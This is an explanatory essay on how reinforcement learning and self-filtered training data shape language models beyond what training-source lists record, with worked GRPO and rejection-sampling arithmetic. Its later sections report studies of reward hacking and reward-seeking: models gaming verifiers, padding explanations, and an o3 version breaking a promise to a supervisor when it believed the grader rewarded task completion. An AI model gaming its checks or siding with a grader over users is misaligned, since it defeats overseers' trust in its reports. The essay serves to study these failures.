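# Capabilities that come from reinforcement learning and a model's own data rather than from documents

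## What a list of training sources records, and what training can add

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. Later they train it on its own attempts at tasks, with a program scoring each attempt. A list of documents describes the early training fairly completely. The later training can change what the model does while adding at most a set of questions to that list.

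### Training on text, then training by reward

In early training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not yet had any training by reward. One well-documented example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

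A base model given a question may answer it or may write more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers can correct this by writing sample answers and training the model to predict those too, but the model is still learning from documents.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make what the model did in higher-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in lower-scoring attempts less likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier is the program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded, for example by comparing the final answer with a key or running code to see whether it works. An environment consists of the task, the tools and the rules within which the model acts and is scored.

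Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and they describe several training environments. In one, the model is given a software project with a known bug. It can edit and run the code, and the verifier reruns the tests that failed before. Another is a copy of the rental site Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Some environments use a second language model as the judge. When a fixed check does the scoring, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

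Developers can also use a model's own output as training documents. They have the model generate many answers, keep those that pass a check, and train the model to predict them. This is called rejection sampling, and DeepSeek used it alongside reinforcement learning.

Such training produces a great deal of text that did not exist before the run began. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, DeepSeek's researchers took 32 questions at each step and drew 16 rollouts per question, for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later.

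### What people use a source inventory for

A source inventory is a list or summary of the documents and datasets used to train a model. A few inventories are complete. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches every document in it. For one OLMo model, the data comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, broken down by training stage.

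Most lists of training sources are far less detailed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers the model Claude Opus 5 and follows a disclosure template that the European Union introduced in 2025. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names a few large collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data but has no entry for rollouts or verifiers.

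The oldest argument for listing training sources concerns rights. *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), a policy paper on the EU's AI Act, points out that authors who have opted out of text mining cannot check whether a developer respected their choice unless they know what data the developer used. People whose personal data went into a model need the same information before they can ask to have that data corrected or deleted. These reasons apply regardless of what the model learned. The paper argues that storing personal data in a training set is already a privacy problem, even if the model never repeats it.

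Inventories also help people find errors. When an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the OLMoTrace tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original page and judge whether to trust it. When a model's statement is false, the same search can find the page that contains it. But Liu and colleagues note that a verbatim match does not establish that the document caused the output.

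The remaining use of such a list is to predict what a model can do. People expect a model to know chemistry if the list includes chemistry handbooks, and they hope it can't carry out a dangerous technique if the developer has removed every paper on it. Warso and colleagues rest part of their case for researchers' access on a "direct link between training data and model behavior". Predicting from a list of documents requires a stronger version of that idea, that everything a model can do was in the documents it was trained on. This assumption was easier to hold when they were writing, in June 2024. Barber and Denain trace the start of the current wave of reward training to o1, which OpenAI released that September.

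### A fact, a skill and a disposition

How safe the assumption is depends on whether the model has acquired a fact, a skill or a disposition. A fact, such as gallium's melting point of about 29.8 °C, fits in a single sentence, and a model that has never seen it will not arrive at it by practice. A skill, such as factoring polynomials, is a procedure that works on cases nobody has shown the model. A disposition, such as checking its work before answering, is a tendency to do one thing rather than another when both are possible.

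The assumption holds best for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in OLMo's training corpus with how well the model recalled them at six points during pretraining. Frequency strongly predicted recall, and the relationship appeared early and grew stronger as training went on.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for the same pattern in models whose training data they could not inspect. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used an automatic system to check whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models they fitted the resulting quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, to a curve:

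$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

*P* is the number of weights, in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the model had read about it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. On the steepest part of the curve, ten times as much literature goes with a quality score roughly 0.1 higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model not included in the fit, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

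Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance in the scores, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. Even for facts, then, someone who has only the list of sources is missing the better predictor, model size. The study is correlational, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether the curve also holds for knowledge of procedures.

Reward can teach a model a fact, but only if somebody has recorded that fact. DeepSeek's reward training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. If one of them was about the melting point of gallium, a model could guess among the options, receive a reward for the right one, and retain the fact, with the answer key serving as the source document.

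A program can check factoring without an answer key. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on building environments in bulk, defines an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. For factoring, the template is an instruction to factor the polynomial that follows. The generator picks two factors, such as (*x* + 4) and (*x* − 3), and multiplies them to produce the question, *x*² + *x* − 12. The verifier multiplies the model's proposed factors and compares the product with the question. The Sudoku verifier in *RLVE* also works without a stored solution, by testing a completed grid against the rules of the puzzle. The model can practise on more polynomials than all the algebra textbooks contain, while adding at most one line to the list of training sources.

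A list of pretraining documents may reveal little about how well a model performs a skill, as DeepSeek's figures show. DeepSeek-R1-Zero correctly answered 15.6% of the questions on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, at the start of its reward training and 77.9% at the end. Its pretraining corpus, which included a large share of mathematics, did not change. Whether the base model already had the ability but seldom used it is a separate dispute. The later training that led to the finished DeepSeek-R1 was followed by better results in programming but not in factual recall. R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2029, compared with 1444 for R1-Zero, while its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 30.1%, compared with 30.3%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the developers did not aim that training mainly at facts.

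Tracing is also less informative about skills than about facts. Liu and colleagues ran their tool on an OLMo model's correct answer to an AIME problem. One line of the answer, which calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared verbatim in the later training data. That line is close to a fact, and the match doesn't show how the model learned that the problem required this calculation.

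DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded only for the correctness of its final answer and the format of its response. During training, its responses still grew longer and it went back over its own steps more often; at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. DeepSeek-AI say this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning, but they also say that the base model had seen a significant amount of written-out reasoning in pretraining. The model had therefore probably read many examples of people checking their work. A list of sources might have revealed those examples, but it would not have shown that the model would develop a disposition to check its own work.

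Reward can just as easily teach a model to game a test. The factoring verifier above would accept "1 times (*x*² + *x* − 12)" because it multiplies out correctly. Unless the developer rules that answer out, the model can collect the reward without factoring anything. In a similar example from practice, one researcher told Barber and Denain that a model in a software environment may look up a later version of the project, in which somebody has already fixed the bug.

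*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, a later OpenAI model, that separates this disposition from the facts it depends on. The researchers took versions of o3 from its reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and trained them further on synthetic documents that instilled one of two opposite beliefs about what graders prefer. The difference in behaviour between the two beliefs shows how much a model acts on what it believes the grader prefers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this difference grew over the course of the reinforcement learning run, so the model's readiness to act on the belief increased during reward training, even though the belief itself came from documents. In one transcript, which the researchers acknowledge they cherry-picked, a user asks for an odd number, metadata reveals that the grader rewards even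 numbers, and the model gives an even one.

### Three grades of "no source documents"

A claim that a model learned something without source documents can mean several things. In the strictest sense, it means that the model trained on no human data. For example, people gave the game-playing system AlphaZero only the rules of chess or Go and a way to tell who won, and it generated its own training data, so a list of its training sources would be empty.

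A looser sense allows human-written problems but no human solutions. The reward stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, taken alone, fits this sense. DeepSeek's mathematics set holds 26,000 exam and competition questions with their final answers, and an attempt scores 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The model had no worked solutions to copy. Human knowledge still came in through the choice of questions and the answer key. An inventory of training sources would list the question set, from which a reader could infer the subject the model had practised but not the methods it ended up with.

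A model with random weights could not read the questions it is rewarded for answering, so language models first train on other data, mostly web text. The loosest sense of the phrase therefore covers a base model that has trained on web text and then trains for reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a whole fits this sense. Its developers speak of "pure" reinforcement learning, but that describes only the stage after pretraining. DeepSeek-AI explains that pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

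Most current language models are of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on "diverse datasets" and then reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, followed by further training. It also has a section on reward hacking, in which a model games the verifiers in its reinforcement learning environments. For models like these, an ability "without source documents" is one that no document taught during reinforcement learning, but it may have come from the trillions of tokens the model was trained on earlier.

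How much can anyone infer about what a model can do from a list of its sources, if it learned some of its behaviour from documents and some from scored attempts? What could developers record, or outsiders test, where the list falls short?

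## How rewards for checked answers train a skill

A verifier often returns just 1 or 0, which is at most one bit of information per attempt, and the training algorithm must use that to adjust billions of weights. It compares the model's attempts with one another, using arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand.

### One training step

For the earlier factoring problem, *x*² + *x* − 12, the training program gives the model the question but never a correct solution, and has it write eight separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Suppose two attempts end in (*x* + 4)(*x* − 3) and six end in something wrong. The verifier multiplies out each answer and returns 1 for the two correct attempts and 0 for the other six.

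The aim is to raise the average score. If π_θ(*o*|*q*) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes response *o* to question *q*, and *r* is the verifier's score, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)}\big[r(q,o)\big]$$

In pretraining, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It can't do that with a verifier, which is an outside program that returns a bare number. The policy gradient gets round the problem by differentiating the probability of the response instead:

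$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(q,o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o|q)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make this response more likely, and the score determines how far to move them. The baseline *b* is roughly the expected score on this question. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy and makes responses that score below it less likely.

Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers developed and used for R1-Zero, takes it from the other attempts at the same question. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

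$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Other results in a group of eight give other advantages:

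| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer if it is the only one among the eight attempts, but only slightly if the model usually gets the question right. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

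The model therefore learns almost nothing from very hard problems. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. Sixteen attempts per question, the number DeepSeek used, raise the chance only to 1.6%. Developers need to start with a model that already succeeds sometimes, or with easier problems. Researchers disagree about whether the training can give a model abilities it lacked altogether.

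The full objective in *DeepSeek-R1* adds two restraints on how far the model moves:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)}$$

The ratio ρ compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was when the model wrote it. These differ because DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 responses at a time and then used them for 16 updates. Once a response's probability has moved by more than the fraction ε in the intended direction, the clip stops that response from moving it further. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where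 it started over the whole run.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which predicts the reward from a partial response. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. In their comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its default settings but came close after tuning. The case for GRPO is therefore largely that it needs fewer computing resources and is more convenient.

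GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so if a correct attempt contains a pointless paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely too. Over many attempts, habits that tend to accompany correct answers become more common, even if the verifier does not check for them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated policy, a small table of action probabilities trained with GRPO. The actions had a trait that was correlated with their quality but was not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. These changes followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

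### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released its account of R1-Zero as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version that September. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Developers commonly train a base model on sample answers before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek deliberately skipped that stage. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering when they write up a solution.

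DeepSeek prompted the model to reason between two markers and then give its answer. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To check accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a key or ran the model's code against test cases. The format was correct if the reasoning appeared between the markers. No rule covered the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network judge the reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

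Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised R1-Zero's final score on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%, well above the average for the people who took the competition. Responses grew steadily longer during training, until the model was generating hundreds or thousands of tokens to explore a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation. This is hard to reconcile with the jump in both length and accuracy at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length. The model did learn to use the extra length, but the developers' earlier limit had been restricting it.

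The best-known example of reflection comes from a version of the model partway through the run. Asked about the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, the model squared both sides and expanded the result into a fourth-degree equation. It then stopped, wrote "wait" several times, and started again from the first squaring. The researchers call this an "aha moment". The reward did not depend on whether the model rechecked its work. But rechecking catches mistakes, so it should appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and GRPO would then strengthen it as it did the trait in the simulation. A habit has to occur at least occasionally before it can spread this way, and the first instances most likely came from the written-out reasoning in the pretraining data.

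R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

Later work has improved the recipe and raised questions about some of the original results. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reviews the main successors. With one of them, DAPO, a 32-billion-weight model achieved a better AIME score than DeepSeek had reached using R1-Zero's method on a model of that size, and it took half as many steps. DAPO uses dynamic sampling to deal with questions on which every attempt gets the same score. DAPO's developers also reported that plain GRPO scored far lower and collapsed when they tried it, which suggests that the recipe was harder to reproduce than the algorithm's simplicity implies. Another successor, Dr. GRPO, removes a bias in GRPO that inflates response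 length. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses may therefore have come from the algorithm, without improving the reasoning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write that "every frontier lab is scaling RL", but they give no figure for the computing power that labs now use for it. The statement appears in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the o3 experiment on beliefs about graders.

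### What such a run leaves to list

A reinforcement learning run leaves behind prompts, answer keys and verifier code. Besides the mathematics and science questions, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found them difficult to check.

DeepSeek's list of training data seems to be incomplete, even though this model is unusually well documented. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, a total of 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the reasoning sets it lists contain at most 88,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, describes R1-Zero's training data as coming from "unknown sources".

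Verifiers can also incorporate human work that never appears in the model's training text. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their test cases. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. The researchers used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. Those submissions therefore affect which programs pass when a model trains against the tests, even if the model never reads them.

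None of these records shows which method the model learned. To factor *x*² + *x* − 12, it might look for two numbers that multiply to −12 and add to 1, or it might use the quadratic formula to find the roots, 3 and −4, and build the factors from those. The verifier returns 1 either way. Which method the model learns depends on how often it tried each one and how often each gave the right answer, but the prompts and the verifier code would be the same in both cases. Someone would have to read the rollouts or test the model to find out.

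### Learning what the verifier accepts

The model learns whatever the verifier accepts, which may not be what the developer intended. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same response, and no rule in its reward discouraged this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers gave R1 an added reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made its responses more readable but slightly reduced performance. They also trained R1 on scores from a neural network that predicted human preferences, but used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

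In most real training runs, nobody can measure how far a verifier departs from the developer's intention, because the verifier provides the only score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where this can be measured. The task uses small programs that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so the researchers could compute exactly which features were responsible for each decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing those features. An exact verifier rewards it for citing them and penalizes it for citing others.

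The researchers then made flawed copies of this verifier and trained the same 4-billion-weight model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect training in the flawed runs. At the start, the model's true score was 0.731 on decision programs it never trained on.

| Verifier used in training | What it rewards | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
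|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the responsible features and no others | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Citing the responsible features, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers did not penalize extra citations, so the model learned to add unnecessary ones. One late explanation cited eight features where three would have been enough. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a developer watching the word count would not have noticed the padding. The outcome-only run failed for the reason given in the first table above. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so the advantages fell to zero and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

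Other flaws did less harm. Random scoring errors weakened the training but did not teach the model a particular trick, and using a language model as the judge did no harm in this setting. The loss from the sufficiency verifier varied in size, but it appeared in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven. These results come from small models, one kind of task and one training recipe.

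Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues also gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The outcome-only verifier did so 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and the sufficiency verifier 20.8%. This rate, together with a short pilot run and the direction of the verifier's errors, predicted which kind of failure would follow. The verifier's code was therefore a better guide to the model's future habits than a list of the training questions would have been.

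A rising reward is not evidence against reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives when a model's average reward can rise while its correctness falls, then produces this effect in a language model. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Evidence also comes from widely used models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the answer for each train instead. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the output classified the given trains correctly. Models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not take this shortcut. This comparison isolates the effect of RLVR less well than Arunkumar's, because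 the models also differ in many other ways.

A reward hack might still come from the pretraining text. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts in the literature. In the first, models inherit any hacking from the base model, and RLVR is fairly robust to a verifier's mistakes. In the second, reinforcement learning actively amplifies hacking, even when there is only a trace of it to begin with. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to, but this doesn't show where the first attempts came from.

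The padding experiment offers a way to combine the two accounts. With the exact verifier, the model cited an average of 5.3 features per explanation early in the run and 3.9 by the end. With the recall-only verifier, the average rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The model was over-citing before it received any reward, so the habit had an earlier origin, but the verifier determined whether it grew or shrank.

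### Reward-seeking

Besides a narrow habit like padding an explanation, a model might learn the much more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

Planting a single belief about the grader would not separate them. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and then writes more of them. It may simply have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore put the grader and another party in conflict. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy on documents with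 the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *f* is the coding style, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party. The first term is how often the model uses the style when it believes only the grader prefers it, and the second is how often it uses the style when it believes only the opposing party does. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's.

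The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes three such style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Covering every combination required training 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. About 4,600 synthetic documents described each party's preference. None showed a model acting on it, so the documents gave the models no example of siding with the grader to imitate.

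Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's gap grew while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was pronounced on two of the four main evaluations, and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents cut the early version's rate of broken promises well below its previous level, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general. That would not explain why the difference in rates between the two beliefs grew from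 16 percentage points early in the run to 78 late in the run.

The researchers checked the measure by applying it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to reward-hack on coding tasks. On the list-comprehension test, the average gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker tendency to hack, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The synthetic documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned.

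The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the measurements became reliable, so failing to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. This is related evidence of reward-seeking, but it is weaker than evidence that a model acts on a grader's preferences.

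*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore why training on many scored tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. A trick that works in one environment earns rewards only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn them in every environment. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be. If real training behaves the same way, the number and variety of a model's environments would predict reward-seeking better than the documents it was trained on.

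## How a model learns from its own filtered answers

Once GRPO has used a rollout for a few updates, the developer can delete it. With rejection sampling, the developer instead saves the successful rollouts as a dataset and trains a model to predict them. The retrained model can write the answers for another round.

### STaR and its successors

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of this loop for language models. Models of the time often answered better if they first wrote out their reasoning, but written-out reasoning was expensive to collect, and many datasets paired each question with a bare answer. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs such a dataset, a pretrained model and about ten worked examples. Each round has four steps:

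1. The model sees the worked examples and then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning wherever the answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now marks the correct answer, and the model writes reasoning to justify it. If this reasoning ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it and removes the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
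4. The developer trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept. This copy writes the answers in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the step with the hint "rationalization." They added it because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, so the loop stalls without it.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 72.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-3 roughly 30 times larger that had also trained on the answers alone. In addition problems, one round of STaR raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was small in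 absolute terms, from 5.8% after training on the answers alone to 10.7% with STaR.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, left out the hint and sampled many more answers. They first trained LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 answers per question. A program discarded answers with a wrong result or faulty arithmetic, and kept one answer for each distinct list of equations. Adding these to the human solutions raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. This is the simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with one round of sampling and one of training.

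ReST-EM repeats the round of sampling, filtering and retraining. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied it to MATH, a set of competition problems. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per problem, kept at most 10 correct ones, and retrained the base model on those. Their largest model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.3 percentage points. It scored 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions, so some of the benefit came from having a better model write the later solutions.

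Singh and colleagues relate their method, ReST-EM, to expert iteration, a 2017 technique. In expert iteration, a slow search finds better answers than the model would give by itself, and the model then learns to imitate them. In ReST-EM, the search consists only of sampling answers and filtering them.

Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones by training one model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions and another on a model-written solution to each. Training on the model-written solutions worked better, even though the human solutions also contained the method. They suggest this is because the model-written text was closer to what the model would produce anyway.

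### How developers use it now

Developers now often run the loop between stages of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling from a partly trained model, and adding about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo were trained the same way.

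*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a recent version of this method. The model interprets images and video for robots and other physical agents. Its developers first trained a model by reinforcement learning and had it write four attempts at each query. A verifier checked the answers, and a language model rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or poorly connected to the image. The developers also favoured queries on which the attempts agreed, because a lone correct answer may be a lucky guess. This filtering left about a million examples.

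The developers then trained the original pretrained model on these examples and on questions with direct answers. They did not continue from the reinforcement-learning model because its outputs had become too narrow. One pass through the loop was enough, and they then did more reinforcement learning.

A model can also learn from its own answers without a filtered dataset. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing a mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them.

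### One round in numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems, the model writes four answers to each, and 30% of the answers are correct. That rate is realistic. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting system, 31.7% of the smaller model's rollouts and 55.0% of the larger model's earned full credit and used the required tool.

The next training set contains 1,200 of the 4,000 answers. If the model had a 30% chance on every problem, all four answers would fail on 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the problems, and 760 problems would be represented. Problems usually vary in difficulty, though, and a mix with the same average gives a different picture:

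| Problems | Chance that an answer is correct | Answers kept | Problems represented | Problems that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 90% | 720 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 medium | 35% | 420 | 246 | 54 |
| 500 hard | 3% | 60 | 57 | 443 |
| 1,000 in total | 30% | 1,200 | 503 | 497 |

Hard problems make up half of the problem set but supply only 5% of the kept answers, while problems the model could already solve nearly every time supply 60%.

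A cap on answers per problem helps a little. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. In this example, a cap of two would cut the easy problems' share to 48% but raise the hard problems' share only to 7%, because a cap cannot add answers the model never found. Progress on hard problems has to come from later rounds. If training doubled the model's success rate on them to 6%, about 110 of them would appear in the next round's data instead of 57.

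### The link to reinforcement learning

With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o|q)\big]$$

Wrong answers are multiplied by zero, so the model learns only from the correct ones, with the same update that ordinary next-token training would make. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection in 2022.

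In practice, the developer trains for many steps on answers from an older copy of the model, π_old. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that this still optimises a lower bound on the average score, provided π_old could have produced any answer the new model might give:

$$J(\theta)\ge\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{old}}\Big[\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\big(1+\log\pi_\theta(o|q)-\log\pi_{old}(o|q)\big)\Big]$$

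The proof applies the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. Only the middle term of the bound depends on the new weights, and it is the usual training objective on the kept answers. The two sides are equal when the two models are identical. The bound loosens as the models diverge, which is a reason to draw fresh answers.

GRPO gives wrong answers a negative weight, whereas filtering gives them zero. GRPO also balances easy and hard problems. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, they get 0.38 each, which adds up to the same total. Without a cap, filtering gives the easier problem seven times as much weight.

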